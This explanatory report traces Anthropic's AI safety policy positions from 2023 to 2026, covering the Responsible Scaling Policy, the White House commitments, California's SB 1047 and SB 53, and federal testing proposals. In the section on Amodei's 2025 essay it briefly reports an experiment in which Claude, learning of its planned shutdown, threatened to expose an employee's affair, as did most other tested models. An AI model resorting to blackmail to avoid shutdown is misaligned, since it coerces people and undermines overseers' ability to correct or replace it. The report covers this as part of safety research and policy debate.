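# Anthropic's call for common AI safety standards alongside regulation, and the political response

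## AI companies, voluntary promises and government rules before 2025

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that builds Claude, a family of artificial intelligence (AI) models. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that rival AI companies agree on common safety standards while governments work on binding rules. Such standards are practices that competing companies agree to follow whether or not the law requires them. People disagreed over whether standards that companies set for themselves lead to regulation or replace it. Amodei, his rivals and American legislators had been arguing over versions of this question since 2023, and there is a fair amount of evidence on it from before 2025.

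Amodei used to work at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and five others, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. It has depended on outside money from early on. At a July 2023 hearing recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Amodei agreed that Google had reportedly invested $300 million for at least a tenth of the company.

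Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a handful of companies build them, training each model on large numbers of specialized chips, testing it, and selling access to it. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, explained to senators why the frontier moves so fast. The number of chips used in training was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of the algorithms was roughly doubling every year. Multiplied together, these factors gave total growth of between sixfold and twentyfold a year. He concluded that lawmakers should write policy for the models expected in two or three years. He said he was building something he considered dangerous because the benefits could be profound, adversaries would carry on if America stopped, and the best safety research needs access to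 powerful models.

### Four kinds of rule

Safety rules for AI companies differ mainly in who can enforce them. They range roughly from a policy one company writes for itself to a standard with the force of law.

| Kind of rule | Who writes it | Who checks it | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private policy | One company | Its own staff and board | Whatever the company decides, plus bad publicity if outsiders find out |
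| Shared voluntary commitment | Several companies, sometimes with a government | Often nobody | Public criticism |
| Transparency requirement | A legislature sets the duty to publish; each company writes its own safety policy | A public authority checks that the company published and told the truth | Penalties for silence or false statements, none for a weak policy |
| Binding standard | A legislature or regulator | The regulator, or outside auditors | Fines, lawsuits or a ban on releasing the model |

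Private policies and shared commitments are both forms of self-regulation, in which an industry writes and polices its own rules and no public authority can enforce them. A practice can move quickly from private policy to shared commitment to proposed law. Anthropic spent the first half of 2023 voluntarily testing whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. On July 21, it and six other companies promised the White House that they would all do such testing. Four days later, Amodei asked Congress to make it compulsory.

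### The Responsible Scaling Policy

In September 2023 Anthropic (2023) adopted an unusually detailed policy of its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. A chess program is at level 1. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2 because the model showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but was too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. A model reaches level 3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeds half the time on a list of tasks that test whether it could copy itself and survive unaided.

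Anthropic promised to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts better algorithms. It aimed to set its warning threshold at about one-sixth of the effective compute it considered dangerous, so that a model just under the threshold in one test would still be below the dangerous level after a fourfold increase. If a model reached the threshold before the security measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic would pause training.

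All the checking was internal. A staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, reported each quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. The board could change the policy after consulting the trust. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing toward disaster, it could also loosen the restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 the company replaced the policy with a new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), to reflect a year's lessons. Anthropic (2024) had told California legislators that its first attempt to apply the policy to a product launch exposed many ambiguities. The company can also weaken the policy when it revises it, and outsiders can do little except compare the two versions.

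Amodei hoped that rivals would copy the scaling policy, his favorite example of what he calls a "race to the top", in which one company's safety practices push others to match them. Fortune (2025) contrasts this with a race to the bottom, in which companies release products as fast as they can and ignore the risks. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies all adopted similar policies within months. Several did. By July 2024, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller company called Magic had frameworks of this kind, and 16 companies had promised at a summit in Seoul to publish one.

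It is harder to say whether Anthropic caused the companies' policies to converge. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* points out that pressure from regulators on all the companies at once could equally explain it. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* acknowledges that the British government was urging frontier developers to adopt this sort of policy in the autumn of 2023. The original idea came from a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. Anthropic was the first major company to adopt such a policy, which probably helped, but the episode is poor evidence that example alone is enough.

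### The White House commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the joint promise of July 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments. Among other things, the companies agreed to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses ("red-teaming"), share information about risks, guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and publish reports on what each new model can do. Commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2.

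The companies meant the commitments to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House (2023) called them a "bridge to government action". Their weak point was apparent on the first day, when AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that some of them called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

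Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the publications of all 16 signatories for evidence, dated up to the end of 2024, that they had kept them. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

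The 53% measures how much an outsider could confirm, and actual conduct may have been better. A company earned a point only if it had published proof, but just one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company may guard its weights well and have good reason not to disclose how, and some signatories hardly train models at all. Still, promises that outsiders can only half confirm are a weak basis for policy. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, because nobody had created a mechanism to monitor the companies or tell the public what they had done.

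The signatories had also promised to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. Five days later, Anthropic (2023) announced the Frontier Model Forum with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its founders wanted it to identify good safety practices, support research and pass information about risks between companies and governments. Members had to show a "strong commitment" to safety, but the announcement did not specify who would judge that or mention inspections or penalties. The six companies that scored highest in Wang and colleagues' study were the forum's six members at the time. This is only mildly encouraging, because the forum may not be the reason for their scores. All six had also signed the White House commitments in the first round, and most of them are very rich.

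The forum had a second job. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be*, described it as a possible lobby for the AI industry and reported that the members also wanted to help craft the rules they would live under. (Agreements among competitors can run into competition law as well, a problem that became pressing only later.)

### Amodei before the Senate

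On July 25, 2023, Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that "private action is not enough". He asked for a binding standard requiring new models to pass safety tests at regular points during training and again before release. Outside experts, including national security specialists in government, would run some of the tests. He said the White House commitments covered this kind of testing for a few companies, and that legislation could extend it to every model and block the ones that failed. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, oversee the process. He accepted that strict tests might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome".

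The senators readily accepted that promises fell short. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, praised the White House commitments but also called them "unspecific and unenforceable". Marsha Blackburn asked Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself, and he said no. Russell wanted a recall power that would force a company to withdraw any system that broke certain rules until the company could prove that the fault would never recur. He argued that this risk would give companies a strong motive to understand how their own systems work.

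Blumenthal also worried about regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the companies they should restrain. He said this often happens to agencies, and he wanted to let citizens sue AI companies directly as a check on a captured regulator.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, later argued that the American and British AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that test models, had set many of their standards together with companies such as Scale AI and Anthropic. This is an incomplete example of regulatory capture, because the institutes had no power to regulate anyone, but they did depend on the companies. Amodei warned the senators that without a way to measure a model's dangers, the regulatory apparatus would be a "rubber stamp". A year later he argued that AI companies knew better than most which precautions work, which any government needs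 to know to set a standard.

### California's SB 1047

California made the first serious attempt in the United States to pass a binding law for frontier AI. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, applied to models that cost at least $100 million to train. According to a California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysis, developers would have had to assess each model's risks, submit to outside audits and answer to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

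Anthropic declined to support the bill as written. In its letter of July 23, 2024, it objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state sue a company over inadequate precautions before any harm occurred. It proposed that each company decide what to put in its own safety plan and publish it. Under this proposal, the state could punish a company for failing to publish or follow its plan, or for lying about it, and could step in if a catastrophe was imminent. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability. Anthropic also wanted to remove the Frontier Model Division from the bill and give companies 15 days, rather than 72 hours, to report a safety incident.

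That was much milder than what Amodei had asked of Congress a year earlier, in 2023. Anthropic explained that AI safety was too young a science for the state to prescribe good practice. Amodei had also told the senators that the science of testing AI systems was immature, but he had concluded that government should fund the science while requiring the tests.

Legislators adopted many of the changes, and on August 21 Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," though Anthropic was not certain of this (Anthropic, 2024). He did not ask Newsom to sign it. Amodei liked the requirement to publish a safety plan and be honest about it, but he remained uneasy about mandatory audits and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred.

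Amodei wrote in the letter that with transparency alone, companies could declare very weak safety practices and face only public disapproval, so the law also needed stronger incentives, such as liability. He also claimed that nothing stopped companies from making misleading statements about their safety plans. This was slightly overstated, because the Federal Trade Commission can pursue any company for deceiving the public, though it would first have to learn that a statement was false. He expected that detailed, prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, meaning 2026 or 2027.

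Other companies were more hostile. Google and Meta wrote to Wiener with objections, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate AI, as ThePrint reported. That argument raises the question of preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The federal CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, for example, overrode most state rules on commercial email, including a stricter California law that had not yet taken effect. Amodei granted that the federal government might in theory be the right level to handle catastrophic risks, but he doubted that Congress would act in time.

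*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton et al., 2024) supported the bill, calling it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Newsom vetoed it on September 29 (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). His stated reason, according to The Hill, was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

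The AI Now Institute accused Anthropic of having "waffled". The letters can also be read more kindly, since the company asked for specific amendments, got many of them and then judged the bill more favorably. But the AI company most associated with safety sent a list of pros and cons to a governor who was under heavy pressure to veto the bill.

Two months later, at a government-hosted AI safety summit in San Francisco on November 20, Amodei said more bluntly that testing absolutely had to be mandatory, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory Safety Tests Needed for AI Models* (2024). American and British government testers had just examined one of Anthropic's models, but only because the company had agreed to let them. He said nothing verified whether companies, including Anthropic, were following the safety plans they had written for themselves. "They just said they will,"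 he said. He thought public attention and employees' consciences had created some pressure, but that it would not be enough in the end. He also wanted any testing requirement to stay flexible because the technology was changing so quickly. In 2025, Anthropic mainly asked lawmakers for a more modest requirement, a legal duty to disclose.

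## 2025: Anthropic asks for a legal duty to disclose safety practices

In the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation through the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Donald Trump's tax and spending package. According to Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*, the original clause would have barred states, cities and counties from enforcing any regulation that specifically targeted AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The ban would have covered laws already in force, and the bill offered no federal rules to replace them.

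Senate rules limit this kind of bill to budgetary matters, so Senate Republicans turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal money. States could keep enforcing their AI laws if they were willing to risk losing that money. Tennessee might have had to stop enforcing its laws on deepfakes and on AI in education, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025).

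Both small and large companies supported the ban. In a letter in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Documents for the Record* (2025), dozens of startup founders wrote that state legislators had proposed more than 600 AI bills that year and that a patchwork of laws would "break" companies like theirs. They hoped Congress would use the pause to write national standards, though the clause did not require it to. Engine, an advocacy group for startups, said that a startup faces $15,000 to $60,000 in costs each time a state adds or amends a privacy law, while a very young startup has about $50,000 a month to work with. This is a fair warning about laws on everyday uses of AI, but it has little bearing on laws for frontier developers, because training a frontier model costs far more than $50,000 a month.

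The ban was also the top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Two White House technology advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, supported it.

### Amodei's article and the Senate vote

Amodei criticized the ten-year ban in a guest essay in the New York Times on June 5. *In 10 years, all bets are off* (Edwards, 2025) reports his prediction that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, so a ban that long made no sense to him. He wanted Congress and the White House to agree on a national transparency standard. Until they did, he would let states pass their own disclosure laws if these were not too burdensome. Some companies already published risk assessments voluntarily, and one could hope that the rest would join them, but "we don't rely on hope in other vital sectors," he wrote,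 as quoted in Sherwood News' *Anthropic CEO Amodei proposes AI transparency standard over 10 year ban*.

He opened with an experiment on Anthropic's own model, Claude. Researchers gave it control of an email account at an invented company. It could learn from the emails that it was about to be shut down and that the one employee able to prevent this was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose him. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, almost all the popular models from other companies that Anthropic tested also resorted to blackmail, and Claude stopped doing so after Anthropic made changes.

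Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Reason that the test was "very contrived". He was right, since the researchers had deliberately left Claude few options. But the public could debate the test only because Anthropic had chosen to publish it, and no federal law required the company to do so.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected to the whole idea, arguing that new regulation would make it harder for competitors to enter the market and so protect Anthropic's profits. It also argued that people have always been able to use knowledge for harm, and that the skills needed to design a pathogen are much the same as those needed to design a cure. Mittelsteadt added that American law would do nothing about bad actors abroad and could get in the way of people using AI for defense.

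This is a weak argument against disclosure in particular. Publishing a safety plan costs very little compared with training a frontier model, so requiring it seems unlikely to keep many competitors out. Mittelsteadt himself thought national transparency regulation was "absolutely the way to go", but he objected to 50 state versions, which he thought could make models harder to understand.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute argued more persuasively that the leading state proposals went well beyond transparency and included audits, liability and in some cases criminal penalties. Amodei could ask states to keep their laws light, but he couldn't force them to. Chilson preferred a federal rule limited to transparency, but the bill didn't include one, so senators had to choose between the ban and the state laws.

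The ban's opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz of Texas that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted some state laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called the compromise "just another giveaway to tech companies," according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. After the deal collapsed, Blackburn joined Cantwell in sponsoring an amendment to remove the ban. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 on July 1.

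Amodei was on the winning side, but his article probably had little to do with the result, because catastrophic risk from frontier models was a side issue. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell talked about robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving vehicles. Blackburn had worried about children's safety online and consumer privacy.

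The vote also left open who should regulate frontier AI. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) found that Congress had seldom overridden state laws on earlier technologies without setting a federal rule in their place. For example, when Vermont required labels on genetically modified food, Congress replaced the state law with a much weaker national one. Fu and Phillips-Robins thought the case for federal regulation was strongest for AI model development, and that transparency was a sensible place to start.

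They also found that Congress is most likely to act when an industry fears a growing number of state laws more than a single federal one. Carmakers, for example, asked for national emissions standards only after New York and Pennsylvania began considering following California. If AI companies behave the same way, Amodei's defense of the states' right to legislate also made the national standard he preferred more likely.

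### The transparency framework of July 2025

Six days after the vote, Anthropic published its own proposal, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), which a state, Congress or an international body could adopt. It limits the duties to the largest developers of the most capable models. The company suggested example cutoffs of around $100 million in annual revenue, or around $1 billion a year in research and development or capital spending. Lawmakers would review the thresholds periodically.

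Each of these developers would have to write a "Secure Development Framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces unreasonable risks. The framework would have to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, as well as harms from a model acting on its own in ways its developer did not intend. The developer would post the framework on a public website, with sensitive details blacked out, and certify that it was complying.

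The company would also publish a system card summarizing how it tested a model, what it found and what it did about any problems. It would have to publish the card when it released the model and update it if it substantially revised the model.

Enforcement would depend mainly on making it illegal for a company to lie about its compliance with its own framework. Employees who reported a lie could then use existing whistleblower protections, many of which apply only when someone reports a violation of law. Anthropic wanted enforcers to concentrate on deliberate misconduct. The announcement did not specify which authority would bring cases or the size of the penalties.

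The companies were already doing most of this, but Anthropic wanted a law because a company can abandon a voluntary practice at any time, and might be more tempted to do so as models became more powerful. Anthropic argued that a legal duty would prevent companies from withdrawing their disclosures. Published plans and test results would also help policymakers decide whether stronger rules were needed.

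The July announcement did not mention liability, which Amodei had wanted alongside transparency in his 2024 letter to Newsom. It warned that rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive" because methods for testing models go out of date within months. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei recalled that it had been hard to convince most policymakers and companies that anything but a laissez-faire approach made sense. That helps explain why Anthropic asked for so little, though the company also defended the light approach on its merits. Later in July, Anthropic repeated the request in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, its otherwise warm response to the White House's AI strategy.

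### California's SB 53

California was the first state to pass a law of this kind. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had asked for advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. The group's June 2025 report recommended a policy of "trust, but verify", and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, drew on it for a much narrower bill, SB 53.

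*SB 53* (2025), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls the bill a "very light-touch approach". The bill closely resembled Anthropic's framework, and both differed greatly from SB 1047, as the comparison below shows.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Anthropic's framework (July 2025) | SB 53 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | The largest developers, with a revenue cutoff of perhaps $100 million | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations |
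| Safety plan | Required, with some precautions set by law | Company writes and publishes its own | Company writes, publishes and follows its own |
| Outside audits | Required | Not included | Not included |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat offenses | Not specified | $1 million per violation |

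SB 53 addresses catastrophic risks, meaning the risk that a model contributes, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. A large developer must explain how it decides that a model has become dangerous, how it responds, how it protects the model weights and whether it uses outside testers. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Companies have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

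The law's most useful feature is that the state can fine a company for breaking its own published plan, which gives legal force to what had been a promise. The company can still weaken the plan, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any significant change. Each plan must also describe the company's approach to incorporating national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". California could therefore enforce common safety standards if competing companies agreed on them and wrote them into their plans, though the law does not require any company to join such an agreement.

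Legislators had softened the bill considerably to meet opponents' objections. They removed the independent audits due to start in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections, which left outside testers who find a problem less well protected than employees. New York legislators had passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, which was awaiting the governor's decision. It allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and gave companies only 72 hours to report an incident.

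Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8. It was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic backs California AI safety bill after Newsom vetoed 1st attempt*. Anthropic argued that without the law, companies building more powerful models could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programs to compete. It reasoned that if every company had to disclose, none would lose by being open. Anthropic also wanted companies to give more detail about their tests and regulators to be able to update the rules, a power similar to one legislators had just removed. It did not ask legislators to restore the audits.

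Senator Scott Wiener made much the same case for the bill. His office's release, *What They Are Saying*, recalled the companies' earlier safety promises and said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments" to create a level playing field and more accountability. The Assembly committee was more skeptical of what companies published on their own. Its analysis noted that system cards varied so widely in detail that some models could look safer than others merely because of how their developers had described them. It also quoted the expert group's comparison with tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer. Stuart Russell, who had testified beside Amodei in 2023, complained in Wiener's release that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops.

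The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still objected. They argued that a small company could build a dangerous model too, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. They also considered a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation. The first objection is a good one, and Newsom had said something similar when he vetoed SB 1047. It is also roughly the opposite of Reason's complaint. Extending the full duties to small developers would close the gap but make it harder for new companies to compete.

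Newsom signed the bill, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Anthropic described it as the United States' first frontier AI safety and transparency requirements for catastrophic risks.

### The White House's charge of regulatory capture

The quarrel with the White House became public in October. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published a speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), that compared people facing AI to children who fear the shapes in a dark bedroom, then turn on the light and find real creatures instead of a pile of clothes on a chair. He said he was "deeply afraid" as well as optimistic, and he urged the public to make demands on companies like his. People worried about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, should "force us to publish details on this".

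Sacks, the White House's "AI czar", responded on X the next day. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark found the attack "perplexing" because he thought the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). The investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

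Amodei (2025) replied on October 21 in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. Much of the statement described Anthropic's good relations with the government, including a $200 million agreement with the Department of War and his public praise for Trump's AI strategy. On the state-law ban, he said Anthropic had opposed a single provision that would have blocked state action without offering a federal alternative. He still preferred one national standard but said AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. He noted that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

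Amodei was mostly right about startups, although the exemption is not quite complete, because a smaller company that trains a frontier model still has to publish basic information and report incidents. Sacks's claim about the "state regulatory frenzy" is also poorly supported. Forty-one states passed 107 AI laws in 2024, according to figures cited by Fu and Phillips-Robins, and most of them were narrow. Twenty-two states banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual imagery, and 17 regulated AI in political advertising, neither of which legislators needed Anthropic to suggest.

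The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss entirely. Anthropic helped shape a law that, by its own account, formalized what it already did, so compliance would cost it less than it would cost a rival that published little. It later hired Cuéllar, one of the leaders of Newsom's expert group, as its first chief global affairs officer, which at least looks awkward. The fines are also too small to matter to a company of this size. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year, and at that rate the maximum fine for one violation equals about 75 minutes of revenue. But Anthropic's critics in business had wanted an even weaker law, and blocking state laws while Congress does nothing is an odd way to stop companies from writing their own rules.

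### The November interview and the missing call for common standards

In November, Amodei told the CBS program 60 Minutes that he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies", and that this was one reason he had always favored regulation. When Anderson Cooper asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." Rogelberg (2026), in *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*, reported these remarks alongside a common accusation that Anthropic practiced "safety theater", which helped its brand without guaranteeing real safeguards. Amodei told CBS News that people could already verify some of the company's claims, while others depended on the future.

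The laws Amodei supported that year would have relieved this discomfort only slightly. A disclosure law lets the public see how a company decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but the same few people still make the decision. In 2023 he had asked Congress for mandatory testing, which would have moved some of that power to the government, and he returned to the idea in 2026.

Others thought Anthropic had an ulterior motive for supporting even this much regulation. Shortly before the interview aired, Anthropic reported that it had stopped a cyberattack carried out largely by AI. When Senator Chris Murphy expressed alarm, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He believed Anthropic wanted to use regulation to eliminate open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Neither SB 53 nor Anthropic's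 July framework would have banned such models, although a large company releasing one would have had to publish its safety plan and test results.

Anthropic does not appear to have called on its rivals in 2025 to adopt common safety standards voluntarily. The July announcement came closest, mentioning that industry, governments and academics were working on "agreed-upon safety standards". Anthropic expected this to take months or years and offered its disclosure law as a stopgap. It did not propose terms for an agreement or ask other companies to sign one. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei described companies learning from each other's safety policies, saying of his competitors, "Sometimes they do something great and we follow them."

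In 2025, Anthropic asked lawmakers to create a legal duty to disclose safety practices. The following January, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that dealing with AI's risks would take both voluntary action by companies, which should encourage other companies to act as well, and government action that binds everyone.

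## January to August 2026: from disclosure to mandatory testing

By the spring of 2026, states were passing the kind of disclosure law Anthropic had asked for. After California's SB 53, New York enacted a version of its RAISE Act, and Illinois legislators advanced SB 315, which would add independent audits. Anthropic supported all three. On June 10, Amodei wrote that it was time to go beyond transparency.

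In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei defended his earlier position as right for its time. In 2023 and 2024 he had expected AI to become dangerous, but he could not tell exactly how the dangers would appear or which tests would reveal them. A law based on wrong guesses would have wasted everyone's effort. He said Anthropic had run into this problem several times with its own scaling policy. Under a fixed list of safety requirements, items that hardly matter can take up 95% of the work while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. A company can rewrite its policy when that happens, which Congress can't easily do with a law.

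Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, changed Amodei's assessment. According to Anthropic's announcement of the same day, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the model found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Amodei thought biological risks might soon follow. Disclosure does little about such a model, because a company could publish accurate test results showing that its model was dangerous and then release it anyway. SB 53 would allow this if the company's own safety plan did. The timing also fits Amodei's 2024 prediction to Newsom that detailed rules might make sense by 2026 or 2027.

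He compared AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if designed or operated badly. He wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. Frontier models would have to undergo technical testing and auditing, and the government could block or reverse the release of any model that did not meet high safety standards. He thought later systems might be more like nuclear material than aircraft and need tougher rules, but he did not want to write those rules yet.

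Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that these ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Trump had just signed an executive order on government access to models before release, but Quartz noted that the order made this access voluntary.

### Anthropic's legislative proposal

Anthropic (2026) published a detailed framework alongside the essay, mainly for Congress. It covers companies that use more than 10^25 calculations to train a model and that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. California's computing threshold is ten times higher. The spending test would also cover a rich company with almost no sales yet, which California's revenue test does not cover.

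Each company would test its models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. It would then publish three kinds of document:

- a safety framework explaining how it evaluates these risks and decides whether to release a model, which it would have to follow;
- a system card whenever it releases a model that is materially more capable than its earlier ones, or that has materially weaker safeguards;
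- a risk report at least every six months, covering everything it offers to customers and any substantially riskier models it uses only internally.

The public version of the risk report must let a reader follow most of the reasoning and reach a similar conclusion to someone who has seen all the company's information. This is an unusually demanding standard, and it may be hard to meet because companies could still black out trade secrets and security details. The framework also gives companies 15 days to report a serious safety incident, which is slow for a regulator that might need to act quickly and longer than California's deadline for emergencies.

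Within six months of the law's enactment, every company would have to begin working with at least one independent evaluator that had no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, use the company's most capable models and question its staff. It would then publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the company about the level of risk and whether the redactions were appropriate. The evaluator could not reveal confidential information, but the company generally could not restrict anything else it published.

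This is a big improvement on the 2025 proposal, which had no outside examiner. The obvious weakness is that the company chooses its own evaluator, and Anthropic acknowledged that companies might look for a lenient one. It suggested options for policymakers to consider: the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, and a common industry fund could pay them. Anthropic also admitted that a mature profession of independent evaluators did not yet exist.

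Companies would also have to protect their model weights and training systems from outside attackers and their own employees. They would hire people to try to break in, and would report the categories of findings to the government. Evaluators with special access to models would need comparable security.

The penalties could be much larger than those under California's SB 53. An agency could seek fines from companies that failed to test, publish or report, and the fines would rise with repeated violations and worldwide revenue. Anthropic did not propose a percentage. Based on the annual revenue of $7 billion that Amodei reported in October 2025, a 1% fine would have been $70 million, or 70 times SB 53's maximum.

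The framework is more cautious than the essay about stopping a release. It offers several options, and says that policymakers could begin with a lighter version. Under the main option, an agency could act if a company had not published the required documents, if its evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access, or if the company or evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The agency could then fine the company, forbid it to release further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict the use of models already on the market. Legislators could require the agency to go to court first, and bar it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

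Under Anthropic's draft, a company would not need permission before each release, as an aircraft manufacturer does before an airline can fly passengers in a new design. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described Amodei's plan as a power to block a release immediately, "from Day 1", which is stronger than what Anthropic drafted. Releasing an open model would be nearly impossible to reverse, because people would already have downloaded copies. In late July, Amodei rejected a ban on open models but asked for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026).

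Even the weaker versions of the framework reverse part of Anthropic's position on SB 1047. The company had opposed pre-harm enforcement in 2024, but now it was asking for an agency that could act before a catastrophe. Anthropic still worried, with reason, that the government could abuse this power. Quartz reported that the government had put the company on a national security blacklist after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

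Anthropic also said that Congress should override state laws only if it passed a federal law at least as strong as the framework, and only on the specific functions that law covered. Complying with the federal law would not protect a company from lawsuits under state law. These conditions would avoid a problem that Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, found in a rival plan that OpenAI had published eight days before Anthropic's. OpenAI wanted Congress to copy the main features of the state laws into a federal law and then override the states. Khan warned that if Congress did this before federal testers had working methods, the state laws would be gone and nothing functional would have replaced them.

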